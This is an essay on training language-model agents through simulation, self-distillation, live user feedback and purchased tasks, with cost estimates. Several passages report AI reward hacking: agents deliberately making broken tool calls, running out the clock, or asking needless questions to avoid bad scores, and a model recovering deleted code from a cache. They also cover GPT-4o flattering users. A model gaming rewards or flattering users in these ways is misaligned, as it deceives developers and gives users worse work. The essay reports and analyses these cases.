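A simulator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well an agent will learn from it. In group-based RL, a false success can do a lot of damage or none, depending on the other scores in its group. Suppose one of eight rollouts really succeeds and the simulator wrongly passes a second. With correct scores, the second rollout would have an advantage of −0.125. With the simulator's scores it gets +0.75, so the update reinforces the mistake as strongly as the real success. But if the simulator passes all eight, every advantage is zero and the update doesn't reinforce any of the mistakes.

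Mao and colleagues got higher scores by mixing real and simulated practice. After 30 updates in the real benchmark, three mixed schedules scored between 64.5 and 68.5 percent, compared with 63.5 percent for real practice alone, and used 40 percent fewer groups of real rollouts. Each schedule was run only once and tested on 200 tasks, so a lead of 5 points could easily be chance. The results suggest that a company can use that many fewer real rollouts without an obvious loss in performance.

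Hand-built environments also have faults, and a model learns from them. *Learning on the job* (Feng, 2026), a talk on post-training, describes a run in which network problems caused about 10 percent of tool calls to fail. The model's responses kept getting shorter, although the grader didn't reward brevity. At that failure rate, a rollout with ten tool calls has only a 35 percent chance of avoiding a failed call, so doing less work was a good way to avoid a score of zero. In another run, the system discarded any rollout that ran out of time. On a hard problem, the model could make many slow tool calls until time ran out, which kept its failure out of the training data.

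### Learning from a better-informed copy

Simulation gives a model more attempts, while on-policy self-distillation tries to get more from each attempt. The model writes an answer as usual. A second copy of the model, the teacher, then reads the same answer with extra information in its context, such as an error message, a worked example or the record of a long session. Training pulls the first copy's token probabilities towards the teacher's:

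L(θ) = E_y [ Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | x, c, y_<t) ) ]

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

In the first line, x is the task, y is an answer written by the student π_θ, y_<t is the part of y before token t, and c is extra information that only the teacher π_T receives. The KL divergence in the second line measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's probabilities q over all possible next tokens v, and is zero when p and q are equal.

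Suppose the student assigns a probability of 90 percent to hardcoding a phrase and 10 percent to using the translation file. The teacher, whose context includes a complaint about untranslated text, assigns them 20 and 80 percent. The divergence at that token is 1.65 bits, and training reduces it by moving the student's probability towards the translation file. At most other tokens the two copies nearly agree, so the loss is close to zero. Training therefore mainly corrects the student where it made the mistake, whereas a pass/fail score applies equally to the whole rollout. The algorithm holds the teacher fixed during each update so that it can't drift towards the student, losing the effect of the feedback.

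Hübotter and colleagues used this method with error messages from competitive programming problems. Their model scored 48.8 percent, against 41.2 percent for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. They used a symmetric variant of the loss above, which made training more stable. Needing a quarter as many rollouts matters most when each one takes a lot of compute or time, but it's a one-time improvement unless researchers keep finding similar ones.

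Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave the teacher expert demonstrations instead. To test whether a model could absorb new facts, they used articles about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. The model trained by self-distillation answered 89 percent of questions fully correctly, compared with 80 percent for one trained by ordinary imitation of written answers. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98 and 80 percent. In the skill-learning tests, the gains persisted when the model had 128 attempts per problem, which is some evidence that demonstrations add new abilities as well as reliability.

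Self-distillation depends on the model learning well from its context. It did worse than ordinary imitation with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 7 points better with a 14-billion-parameter model. It also took about four times as long to train. Student models sometimes copied odd patterns from their teachers, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

It is less clear how well self-distillation works on problems that the model always fails, where GRPO doesn't help. On programming questions that the model almost never solved in 64 attempts, Hübotter's team found solutions with a third as many attempts. But *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports only marginal gains on cases where every sampled attempt fails, and much larger gains when the model trains on answers written by the teacher. One likely reason is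 that after the model makes an early mistake, the teacher can only give feedback on an answer it would never have written. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, across 1,200 training runs, that when a new task contradicted the model's existing habits, the model learned much more from the teacher's answers than from its own.

Companies can apply the idea to old deployment data without rebuilding the customer's environment. *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises* (Denton, 2026) describes an experiment at Applied Compute, which trains models for businesses. Its coding agent tended to keep exploring instead of submitting its work. The teacher model processed old rollouts with an added hint that time was running out. After distillation, the agent submitted its work in about 60 percent of cases, up from 22 percent, while the share of solutions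 that passed the tests stayed about the same. The method worked better still when the current model wrote one new step from each old record. The experiment corrected one known habit, and Feng describes results from self-distillation in general as narrow so far.

### New skills and forgotten ones

A training loop that runs for decades needs a model that keeps what it learned in earlier rounds. In Shenfeld's experiments, a model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning one after another without losing the earlier skills. A model trained by ordinary imitation lost each skill once training moved to the next.

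Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got a much worse result with Hübotter's version of the method. They trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. The model learned faster with self-distillation at first, reaching 56 percent on a maths competition, compared with 45 percent with GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the self-distilled model's maths score had fallen to 34 percent, barely above where it started, and its tool-use score had dropped to 10 percent, from 49 percent before training. When the teacher's weights followed the student's more quickly, the model collapsed after the third subject. The model trained with GRPO learned more slowly but finished above its starting level in every category.

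The two experiments don't directly conflict, because Shenfeld's team compared self-distillation with imitation, Wang's team compared it with RL, and their teachers had different information. But Wang's result shows that training on its own answers doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its old skills. Wang and colleagues found the most damage on tasks moderately similar to the training material, close enough for the updates to affect them but too different to benefit. They also describe a feedback loop in which a quickly updated teacher picks up the student's errors and teaches them back.

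In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied these choices separately while distilling strong models into weak ones. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and much less on which model wrote the answers. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed proposed giving every weight its own learned rate, so that a new example changes only a few weights substantially. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable", but Javed says the method would require training a new foundation model from scratch.

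### Combining specialists

Another way to avoid forgetting is to train separate copies of a model on coding, law and spreadsheets, and distil them into one general model. The general model attempts tasks from every field, and the specialist in each field acts as its teacher. A company could train its specialists in parallel and replace one without retraining the others.

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest version, with one specialist. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on maths with RL and distilled it back into the original pretrained model. The student scored 45.5 percent on maths, compared with 45.4 for its teacher and 31.3 for the original. Its average on seven general tests rose from 51.4 to 52.1 percent. When the specialist had learned by imitating written solutions instead, the student gained almost as much in maths but lost 4 points on the general tests.

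A larger teacher was less effective than a specialist. A 14-billion-parameter model without maths training barely improved the same student's maths and lowered its score on the general tests by 1 point. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a teacher transfers broad differences between the two pretrained models, while a specialist made from the student's own starting model transfers mainly what it learned about the task.

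That could be a problem when a company moves to a new generation, because the old specialists come from a different pretrained model. But training a larger teacher on maths first made the student's changes more concentrated on maths, so specialists may still be useful across generations. A test with one specialist also can't show whether twenty would interfere with each other. Wang's results give some reason to worry that they would, although that model learned its subjects one at a time. A student learning from all its specialists at once would keep practising the old skills.

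### Training on model output

With simulators and distillation, models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. This may make them worse over several generations, depending largely on whether the original human data stays in the training set.

When each new model trains only on text written by the previous one, rare facts and unusual styles disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each model writes 1,000 documents to train the next. There is a 37 percent chance that the first batch won't mention the fact, in which case no later model will see it. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this decline in a 2024 *Nature* paper by training a series of small language models, each on text from the one before. Keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much smaller.

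If a company adds the generated text to the human text instead of replacing it, the fact stays in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculated the difference this makes for a simple regression model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). When each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error as the one before, so the error after ten generations is ten times the error after one. When the data accumulates, the added errors shrink as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first. They found the same contrast in small language models. The training loop is closer to accumulation if companies keep their original data and deployment keeps adding new records.

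A grader changes the result because it adds information that the model's own output lacks. But it has to be very accurate on hard tasks. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 5 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right 10 percent of the time, 31 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. So a grader that works well on familiar tasks would let many errors into the training set on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, where the company most wants to train.

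Mao's team tested how much a real grader helps by training two copies of one agent for 30 more updates. Both copies saw only simulated pages, which the simulator predicted from the true history of the session. The copy graded by the simulator finished at 51.0 percent, while the copy graded by the real shop finished at 60.0 percent. But a grader can only choose among the answers a model produces, so it can't restore variety the model has already lost, including any lost through RL itself.

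### The "big world" objection

Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake" in the Sequoia Capital interview. His argument, which he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. Any simulator must therefore leave out almost everything, including what a particular investor is thinking or how a particular robot's motors will wear. An agent will always meet situations its training got wrong, so it has to keep learning from its own experience.

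Javed added that people still decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, he said, a company would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to generate the right data. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, replied that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and find and fix their differences from reality, and that few problems will get that much attention.

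The best reply is that a simulator only has to predict the consequences that determine success at a particular task, and a small amount of real data can correct it where it fails. Chen's agents needed only 5,000 real steps after their simulated practice, and Mao's agents did well on a mixture of simulated and real practice. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a similar method in robotics, which adds a small correction network to a simulator and was tested on a toy car following a lane. It still lists the gap between simulation and reality among the most significant practical obstacles.

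Javed accepts much of this reply. He thinks agents should learn from simulators, as long as they build the simulators themselves and correct them from experience. That is close to the proposal that models should practise offline in simulations of what they meet in deployment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* does part of this, since a model simulates the environment, but engineers still collect the records and design the instructions. The remaining disagreement is about how far AI systems can take over the work of correction from people.

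Sutton's point about other minds is harder to answer. A negotiating agent can rehearse an offer against a simulated buyer, but real buyers will change their tactics once every seller uses such an agent, and the old records will no longer match how buyers behave. Simulation can get more training out of each real case, but the agent will still need new cases. If the threefold to sixteenfold savings from online shopping carried over to court trials, which is an optimistic assumption, a law firm with 50 trials a year could train an agent as if it had 150 to 800. That is still a small number for methods that usually learn from many thousands of attempts.

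## Products that train on their users' interactions

A law firm with 50 trials a year has few cases to learn from, but some software products collect thousands of real cases every second. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained two of its models on what users did with the models' output. The smaller one, Tab, is the simplest example of this method.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and in September 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they turned accepted and rejected suggestions into a reward.

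They wanted Tab to stop making suggestions that users would probably reject. Suppose it should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected score of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 percent. A model that maximises this score learns when to show nothing, so Cursor doesn't need a separate filter. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other parts of the code. The method needs suggestions from the current model, so Cursor had to release each update to users before it could compute the next one. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

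The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 25 percent, 100 suggestions would have included 25 useful ones and 75 distractions. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, about 25 of them useful and 54 distracting. Users benefit from fewer interruptions, but the figures provide little evidence that Tab could correctly predict more edits than before.

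### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's larger model, an agent that edits files and runs commands to carry out a request. Users don't accept or reject its work with a single key, so the reward has to come from what they do afterwards. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the cycle:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
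2. Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to change the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting again.

This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The short cycle keeps the training data close to the model's current behaviour. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions to make visible progress.

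The cycle can only improve a model that already works. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, explains that people won't use a bad model, so they won't give feedback on it. Cursor therefore first teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation. Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient", partly because many chips sit idle while Cursor waits for sessions. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, compares live training to the cherry on top of a cake.

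Cursor measured the gains on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users at the same time. The new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often. Users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3 percent.

If Cursor assigned users at random and the groups were large, the test is good evidence that the new version caused these changes. It supports the third premise of the long-run claim, that training improves real use, more directly than a benchmark could. But the changes were small: if 80 percent of edits had persisted before, about 82 percent would have persisted afterwards. Jackson and colleagues did not publish sample sizes, margins of error, or how many five-hour cycles produced the gains.

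Persistence is also an imperfect measure of quality. An edit with an undiscovered bug persists as well as a correct one. A model can also raise persistence by attempting only safe edits, and Composer at one point learned to do something very similar.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples couldn't count against it. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has one chance in five of succeeding. An honest attempt has an expected score of −0.6, while a broken tool call gets no score. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. The agent Feng described had similarly avoided bad scores by running out of time.

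Composer's second hack was harder to recognise because it involved asking clarifying questions, which Cursor wants Composer to do when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid the penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. The reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

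Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so their complaints alert developers to each hack. The argument is partly right, but Cursor caught the unnecessary questions through its own monitoring, and monitoring can catch cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this kind of cheating with automated monitoring tools.

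Complaints are most useful when users can see that something has gone wrong. They provide much less protection against faults that users like.

### When users approve of worse answers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and praise bad ideas. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspected that together they caused the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

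According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline tests missed the flattery before launch and some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the A/B results were good. The A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. They measured largely the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, so they were unlikely to reveal a fault in that reward.

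OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target but takes longer to measure. Someone who follows flattering business advice may not discover the mistake for a year, and may never connect it with the chatbot. Programmers often find out within a day that their code doesn't work, which makes coding one of the easier fields for this kind of training.

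OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because the flattery was blatant. If each of several hundred releases made a model slightly more flattering, an A/B test of any one release probably wouldn't detect the change. Companies that update their models every few hours therefore also need measures of quality that don't depend on users' approval.

### An assistant with 800 weekly users

Most organisations have far fewer users than Cursor or OpenAI. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, tried the loop on an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about topics such as company policies, holidays and the cafeteria menu. More than 30,000 people had access to it, and about 800 used it each week, asking around 2,000 different questions. In three months, users gave 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings, or roughly one rating for every 20 questions.

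The team looked for complaints it could trace to a single component. The assistant's router, which sends each question to one of seven specialised systems, had caused 26 of the 495 complaints. For example, it had sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the system for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. A second component, which rephrases questions before a search, caused an estimated 3.2 percent of complaints. The other 91.5 percent had neither cause.

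The team replaced the 70-billion-parameter router with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on corrected examples. Accuracy stayed at 96 percent, and the delay fell from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds. For rephrasing, the team had only four suitable failures to learn from, so it used a large model to write 5,000 synthetic examples based on them. A small model trained on most of these examples scored 77.5 percent on the rest, compared with 73.8 percent for the large model it replaced. The difference is roughly 18 correct answers out of about 500 test questions.

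The main benefit was lower cost. The two replacements together saved about one second of a typical 12-second response, and fixing both faults completely would have prevented only about 8 percent of the complaints. The team also had to read 250 complaints by hand to find the rephrasing errors, and Shukla and colleagues consider this manual review unworkable on a larger scale. With so few ratings, the loop could make known components cheaper, but it gave the team little to train on for most of the assistant's failures.

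### A fleet of 96 robots

With robots, researchers can vary the amount of deployment data by changing the size of the fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 96 two-armed robots shared one model. In one task, a robot puts a phone, case, charger, cable and manual into a box and closes it, which takes two to three minutes. The robots had first learned from human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

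When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searches all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains the shared model more often on what the robots did at those moments. In a 16-robot fleet, the model's success rate was 79.2 percent when training began. It rose to 86.7 percent with this search, but fell to 64.2 percent when the model simply imitated successful attempts without it.

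The largest fleet trained for one working day, or about 660 robot-hours. The researchers then tested the model in 120 trials on two robots that hadn't taken part. It succeeded in 98.3 percent of the trials, with failures down from 25 to 2. That success rate was nearly 12 percentage points higher than with a fleet of 16 robots, one-sixth the size. With only eight robots, the model ended up worse than it started, possibly because the robots hadn't recorded enough varied successes to match the different ways they failed.

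In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 robots for four hours to train one model on eight tasks at once, from restocking shelves to brewing tea. The average score on the four longest tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 means completing every step without help.

Both fleets had staff ready to reset the scene while they practised. A robot in a customer's home would rarely get such help, and its owner might not record whether it had succeeded. The robots received updated models many times during each run, but they practised the same tasks throughout. The fleet packing phones was down to two failures in 120 trials, so it would gain little from more practice at that task and would need a new one to improve further.

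### Longer tasks bring less feedback

Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result. Each reaction should then be more informative, because the user is judging finished work, but there will be far fewer reactions. A programmer who checks an agent every ten minutes can give 48 reactions in an eight-hour day, but only two if the agent works for four hours at a time.

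Late feedback also conflicts with a fast training cycle. Cassano said that Cursor was trying to shorten its cycle while it worked out the right settings, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks got longer. If a task takes a week, the user is reacting to a model that is at least a week old. Cursor would have to either keep the same model in use until the results came in or train on sessions with an outdated model.

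Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit or blame. One Composer session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final score. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added self-distillation with a short hint inserted at the faulty step, but this works only for mistakes that Cursor can identify. Wang and colleagues instead trained a second model to estimate, at any moment, how likely a robot was to finish the task. An action that raises the estimate can then earn credit before the task ends, provided the estimate is accurate.

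In a simulation, a company can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the task. Dzhulgakov gives 16 or 128 attempts per prompt as typical numbers, whereas a live session provides only one. If a user reacts badly to a single attempt, the model may have done poor work or the request may have been extremely hard. Several attempts at the same request would distinguish the two. Feng gives the example of a recorded customer-support conversation, which shows how the customer responded to the agent's reply but not how the same customer would have responded to a different one. Failed experiments in live use also waste customers' time, so a company can't explore unusual strategies as freely as in simulation.

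Having many users partly makes up for the missing repetition, because differences between their requests average out. Suppose a habit raises the chance that a session satisfies the user from 50 to 51 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 40,000 sessions with the habit and 40,000 without it to detect the difference reliably. One user running 20 sessions every working day would take 16 years to produce that many. If the habit raised satisfaction to 60 percent, about 800 sessions in total would be enough, or two months of work. A single user's reactions can therefore reveal serious faults, but not the small improvements that Cursor gets from its whole user base.

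Human assistants learn from one person much faster because they can understand a complaint and change what they do next time. Feng hopes that models will eventually learn from written comments this way, but says the general problem is unsolved. Cursor is interested in adapting Composer to particular organisations. Data from one organisation would be more relevant to its own work, but there would be much less of it.

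### Gains over more than a year

A claim that progress can continue for decades requires evidence that gains accumulate over many cycles. The published results for Tab and Composer each compare one version with another, NVIDIA's study lasted three months, and the robots trained for hours. Small gains can add up quickly. If Cursor repeated Composer's 2.28 percent improvement every month, edits would persist 31 percent more often after a year. But if 80 percent of edits persisted at the start, the rate would reach 100 percent in about ten months, and Cursor would then have to measure progress on harder work.

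Adding up the results of successive A/B tests would probably overstate the total gain, because companies tend to release the versions that test well, and some of those do well partly by luck. A company could measure the cumulative gain more reliably by keeping a small random group of users on an old version of the model for a year. It would also have to keep the rest of the product the same for both groups, or the result would include improvements to the editor as well as the model.

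Cursor's recent history shows how difficult that would be. Composer 2.5 followed Composer 2 within months, and Cursor credited its improvement to larger-scale training, harder environments and new learning methods, without mentioning the five-hour cycle. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* places Composer 2.5 third on an independent index of coding agents, at about a tenth of the leader's cost per task. This is a strong result for a specialised product, but it doesn't show how much users' reactions contributed.

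Cursor then trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* presents it as the company's first model for more than software engineering. The training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how developers worked with agents. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and by the end of November the editor had been renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026).

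Data from Cursor's users had therefore helped train a broader model, which is the kind of recycling that the long-run claim requires. But the training method, the mix of data and the range of tasks had also changed. To isolate the users' contribution, Cursor would have to train a second version without their data and compare the two.

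## What it costs to build training tasks

Deployment data can teach a model only about work that people already give it. For other work, an AI company has to build or buy tasks, so the training loop depends on a steady, affordable supply of new ones.

### Prices in early 2026

Barber and Denain published the most detailed public account of the trade in training tasks in January 2026. They interviewed nine people and received written answers from nine others. These sources worked at frontier laboratories, smaller model developers and start-ups that sell environments. Barber and Denain quote them anonymously and don't explain how they chose them. The prices they report are therefore those that well-placed sources were willing to disclose, and some of these sources had a commercial interest in selling tasks.

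Several interviewees said a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Companies typically signed contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. At $1,000 a task, a $400,000 contract buys 400 tasks.

The environment a task runs in is an additional cost. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Many tasks can share one copy. If 200 tasks do, the website copy adds $100 to the cost of each task, and the Slack-like copy adds $1,500.

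The interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to growth. One founder said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and a researcher worried about contractors who secretly use a language model to do the work. Another founder could have earned more just by producing more tasks of the required quality. If vendors can't double their output without lowering quality, a buyer can't get twice as many good tasks by doubling its budget. The prices above may therefore hold only at about the volumes companies were buying at the time.

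### How tasks wear out

A company also has to replace its existing tasks, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. The interviewees considered a task useful only if the model's pass rate is at least 2 to 3 percent and at most about 70 percent.

A model can still learn from tasks at the upper limit. At a pass rate of 70 percent, 94 percent of groups of eight rollouts contain both a success and a failure, which gives the model a training signal. But its pass rate on that task can rise by at most 30 percentage points, and the same compute could produce a larger gain on a harder task.

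Every improvement in the model moves its tasks towards that limit, so the faster the model improves, the sooner its tasks wear out. Suppose each new model has five times the odds of success of the one before. A task that starts at a 2 percent pass rate then goes to 9, 34 and 72 percent, and is worn out after three new models, or 18 months at two models a year. If each model improved the odds 25-fold, the task would wear out after two.

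Companies can reduce this problem by buying some tasks before their models can solve them. One interviewee suggested a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, since the ones the model always fails at first become learnable as training goes on. Someone first has to show that a task with no successes can be solved, which may mean paying a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer.

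An environment stays useful for longer than the tasks written for it. Kourabi and Patel describe the website copies as one-time purchases that OpenAI reuses for later models. The company can write harder instructions and new graders for the same copy. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) compares this to a game that players of different strengths can enjoy. A new task in an old environment should therefore cost less than the first task did, unless the harder task also needs a more realistic environment.

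### Mechanize's two estimates

The price of a task is only part of its cost, because the model then has to practise on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that cost for Mechanize in four steps:

- A rollout on a difficult software task would soon produce about 500,000 tokens. The average at the time was around 100,000, and they assumed another year of fivefold growth.
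- At $15 per million tokens, which was what xAI charged customers for Grok 4, a rollout costs $7.50.
- A group of 64 rollouts, the size they attribute to DeepSeek-R1, costs $480.
- A company uses each task about five times across its research and production runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

Mechanize concluded that companies should spend a similar amount on the task itself, and predicted that tasks would cost a few thousand dollars each within about a year. The company sells carefully made tasks, and its essay ends by recruiting engineers to build more of them, so it stood to gain if buyers accepted higher prices. The argument is still worth testing, because a faulty task wastes all the compute spent on it.

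Suppose 30 percent of $100 tasks are faulty, compared with 5 percent of $1,000 tasks, and each task uses $2,400 of compute. The total cost per sound task is then (100 + 2,400) / 0.7, or about $3,570, from the cheaper supplier and (1,000 + 2,400) / 0.95, or about $3,580, from the more expensive one. These totals are nearly equal despite the tenfold difference in task price. If faulty tasks also train models to hack rewards, the more expensive supplier is the better choice.

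The result depends on what compute costs, and Erdil and colleagues valued it at the price customers pay. Anthropic's accounts suggest how far that price can exceed the cost. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers. Quarterly figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) imply revenue of about $16 billion over the same six months. Customers therefore paid more than five times what the compute to serve them cost. At that ratio, $2,400 of tokens costs the developer about $440 to produce, and the cheap tasks in the example come out ahead by nearly half.

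Erdil and colleagues would reply that the selling price is the right one, because a chip being used for training can't also serve paying customers. The selling price is right if customers are waiting for capacity. Anthropic was buying short-term compute at a premium in the third quarter of 2026, so it was probably short of chips. For a company with idle capacity, the lower figure is right. Neither figure includes the compute for updating the model's weights after the rollouts.

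Barnett and colleagues made the other estimate, of 10,000 years of task time, by scaling up DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 maths problems. If each problem takes five minutes, a person would need almost six years to do them all without a break. R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and they wanted a run of 6 × 10²⁶, comparable to the pretraining of a frontier model. Multiplying the task time by the same factor of 1,000 gives about 6,000 years, and they settled on 10,000 as the nearest order of magnitude.

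This estimate assumes that the larger run makes as many attempts at each problem as DeepSeek did and uses as much compute for each hour of human work. With four times as many attempts per task, the run would need only a quarter as many tasks. Barnett and colleagues say they had little data on how many attempts future runs would make.

Building 10,000 years' worth of training tasks would be expensive but possible at current prices. That is 88 million hours, or 11 million tasks that would each take a person eight hours. At $1,000 per task, the total is $11 billion. If each task were a month-long project, only about 550,000 would be needed, and at $20,000 each they would also cost $11 billion. Barnett and colleagues hoped to pay much less by having models rebuild existing software, since the original software provides the correct answers.

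### A price for the whole economy

A broader estimate can start from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which breaks each job down into short task statements. Release 31.0 of its *Task Statements* file (August 2026) has 18,838 statements. If a company needed 1,000 training tasks for each statement and paid $1,000 per training task, it would spend about $19 billion (18,838 × 1,000 × $1,000).

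The number of statements is the only one of these three figures that anyone has counted. The other two can easily be off by a large factor:

| Training tasks per statement | At $200 each | At $1,000 each | At $2,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | $0.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 1,000 | $3.8 billion | $19 billion | $38 billion |
| 10,000 | $38 billion | $188 billion | $377 billion |

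The upper rows are favoured by the fact that many statements describe physical work, which software environments can't host, and that related occupations have similar tasks. If varied training transfers well, a company could also skip much of the list. But a statement can cover many different situations, and 1,000 examples of a legal or medical duty might leave out most of the unusual ones, which favours the lower rows.

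The $1,000 price is more likely to be too low outside software. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys, so $1,000 buys two and a half hours of a lawyer's time before the vendor takes its share. Mechanize's engineers spend about a week on each task, and a 40-hour week of a lawyer's time would cost $16,000 at that rate.

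Compute could cost more than the tasks themselves. Compute for the 18.8 million tasks in the middle case would add $45 billion at Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task, or about $8 billion at the lower figure of $440. Tasks and compute together would then cost between $27 billion and $64 billion for one full set.

Training tasks eventually stop being useful and have to be replaced. If a set lasts two years, replacing it costs an average of $9.4 billion a year before compute, and twenty years require ten sets. At a constant price, ten sets cost $188 billion. If each set costs half as much as the last, the total stays below $38 billion. If each costs twice as much, because the work is harder and needs more expert time, the total is about $19 trillion. Over decades, the total depends far more on how quickly replacement costs rise or fall than on whether the first set costs $10 billion or $30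 billion.

### What laboratories spend

In the middle case, a full set of tasks would cost $19 billion. That is large compared with what companies now spend on tasks, but it is about a fifth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined yearly spending on compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI.

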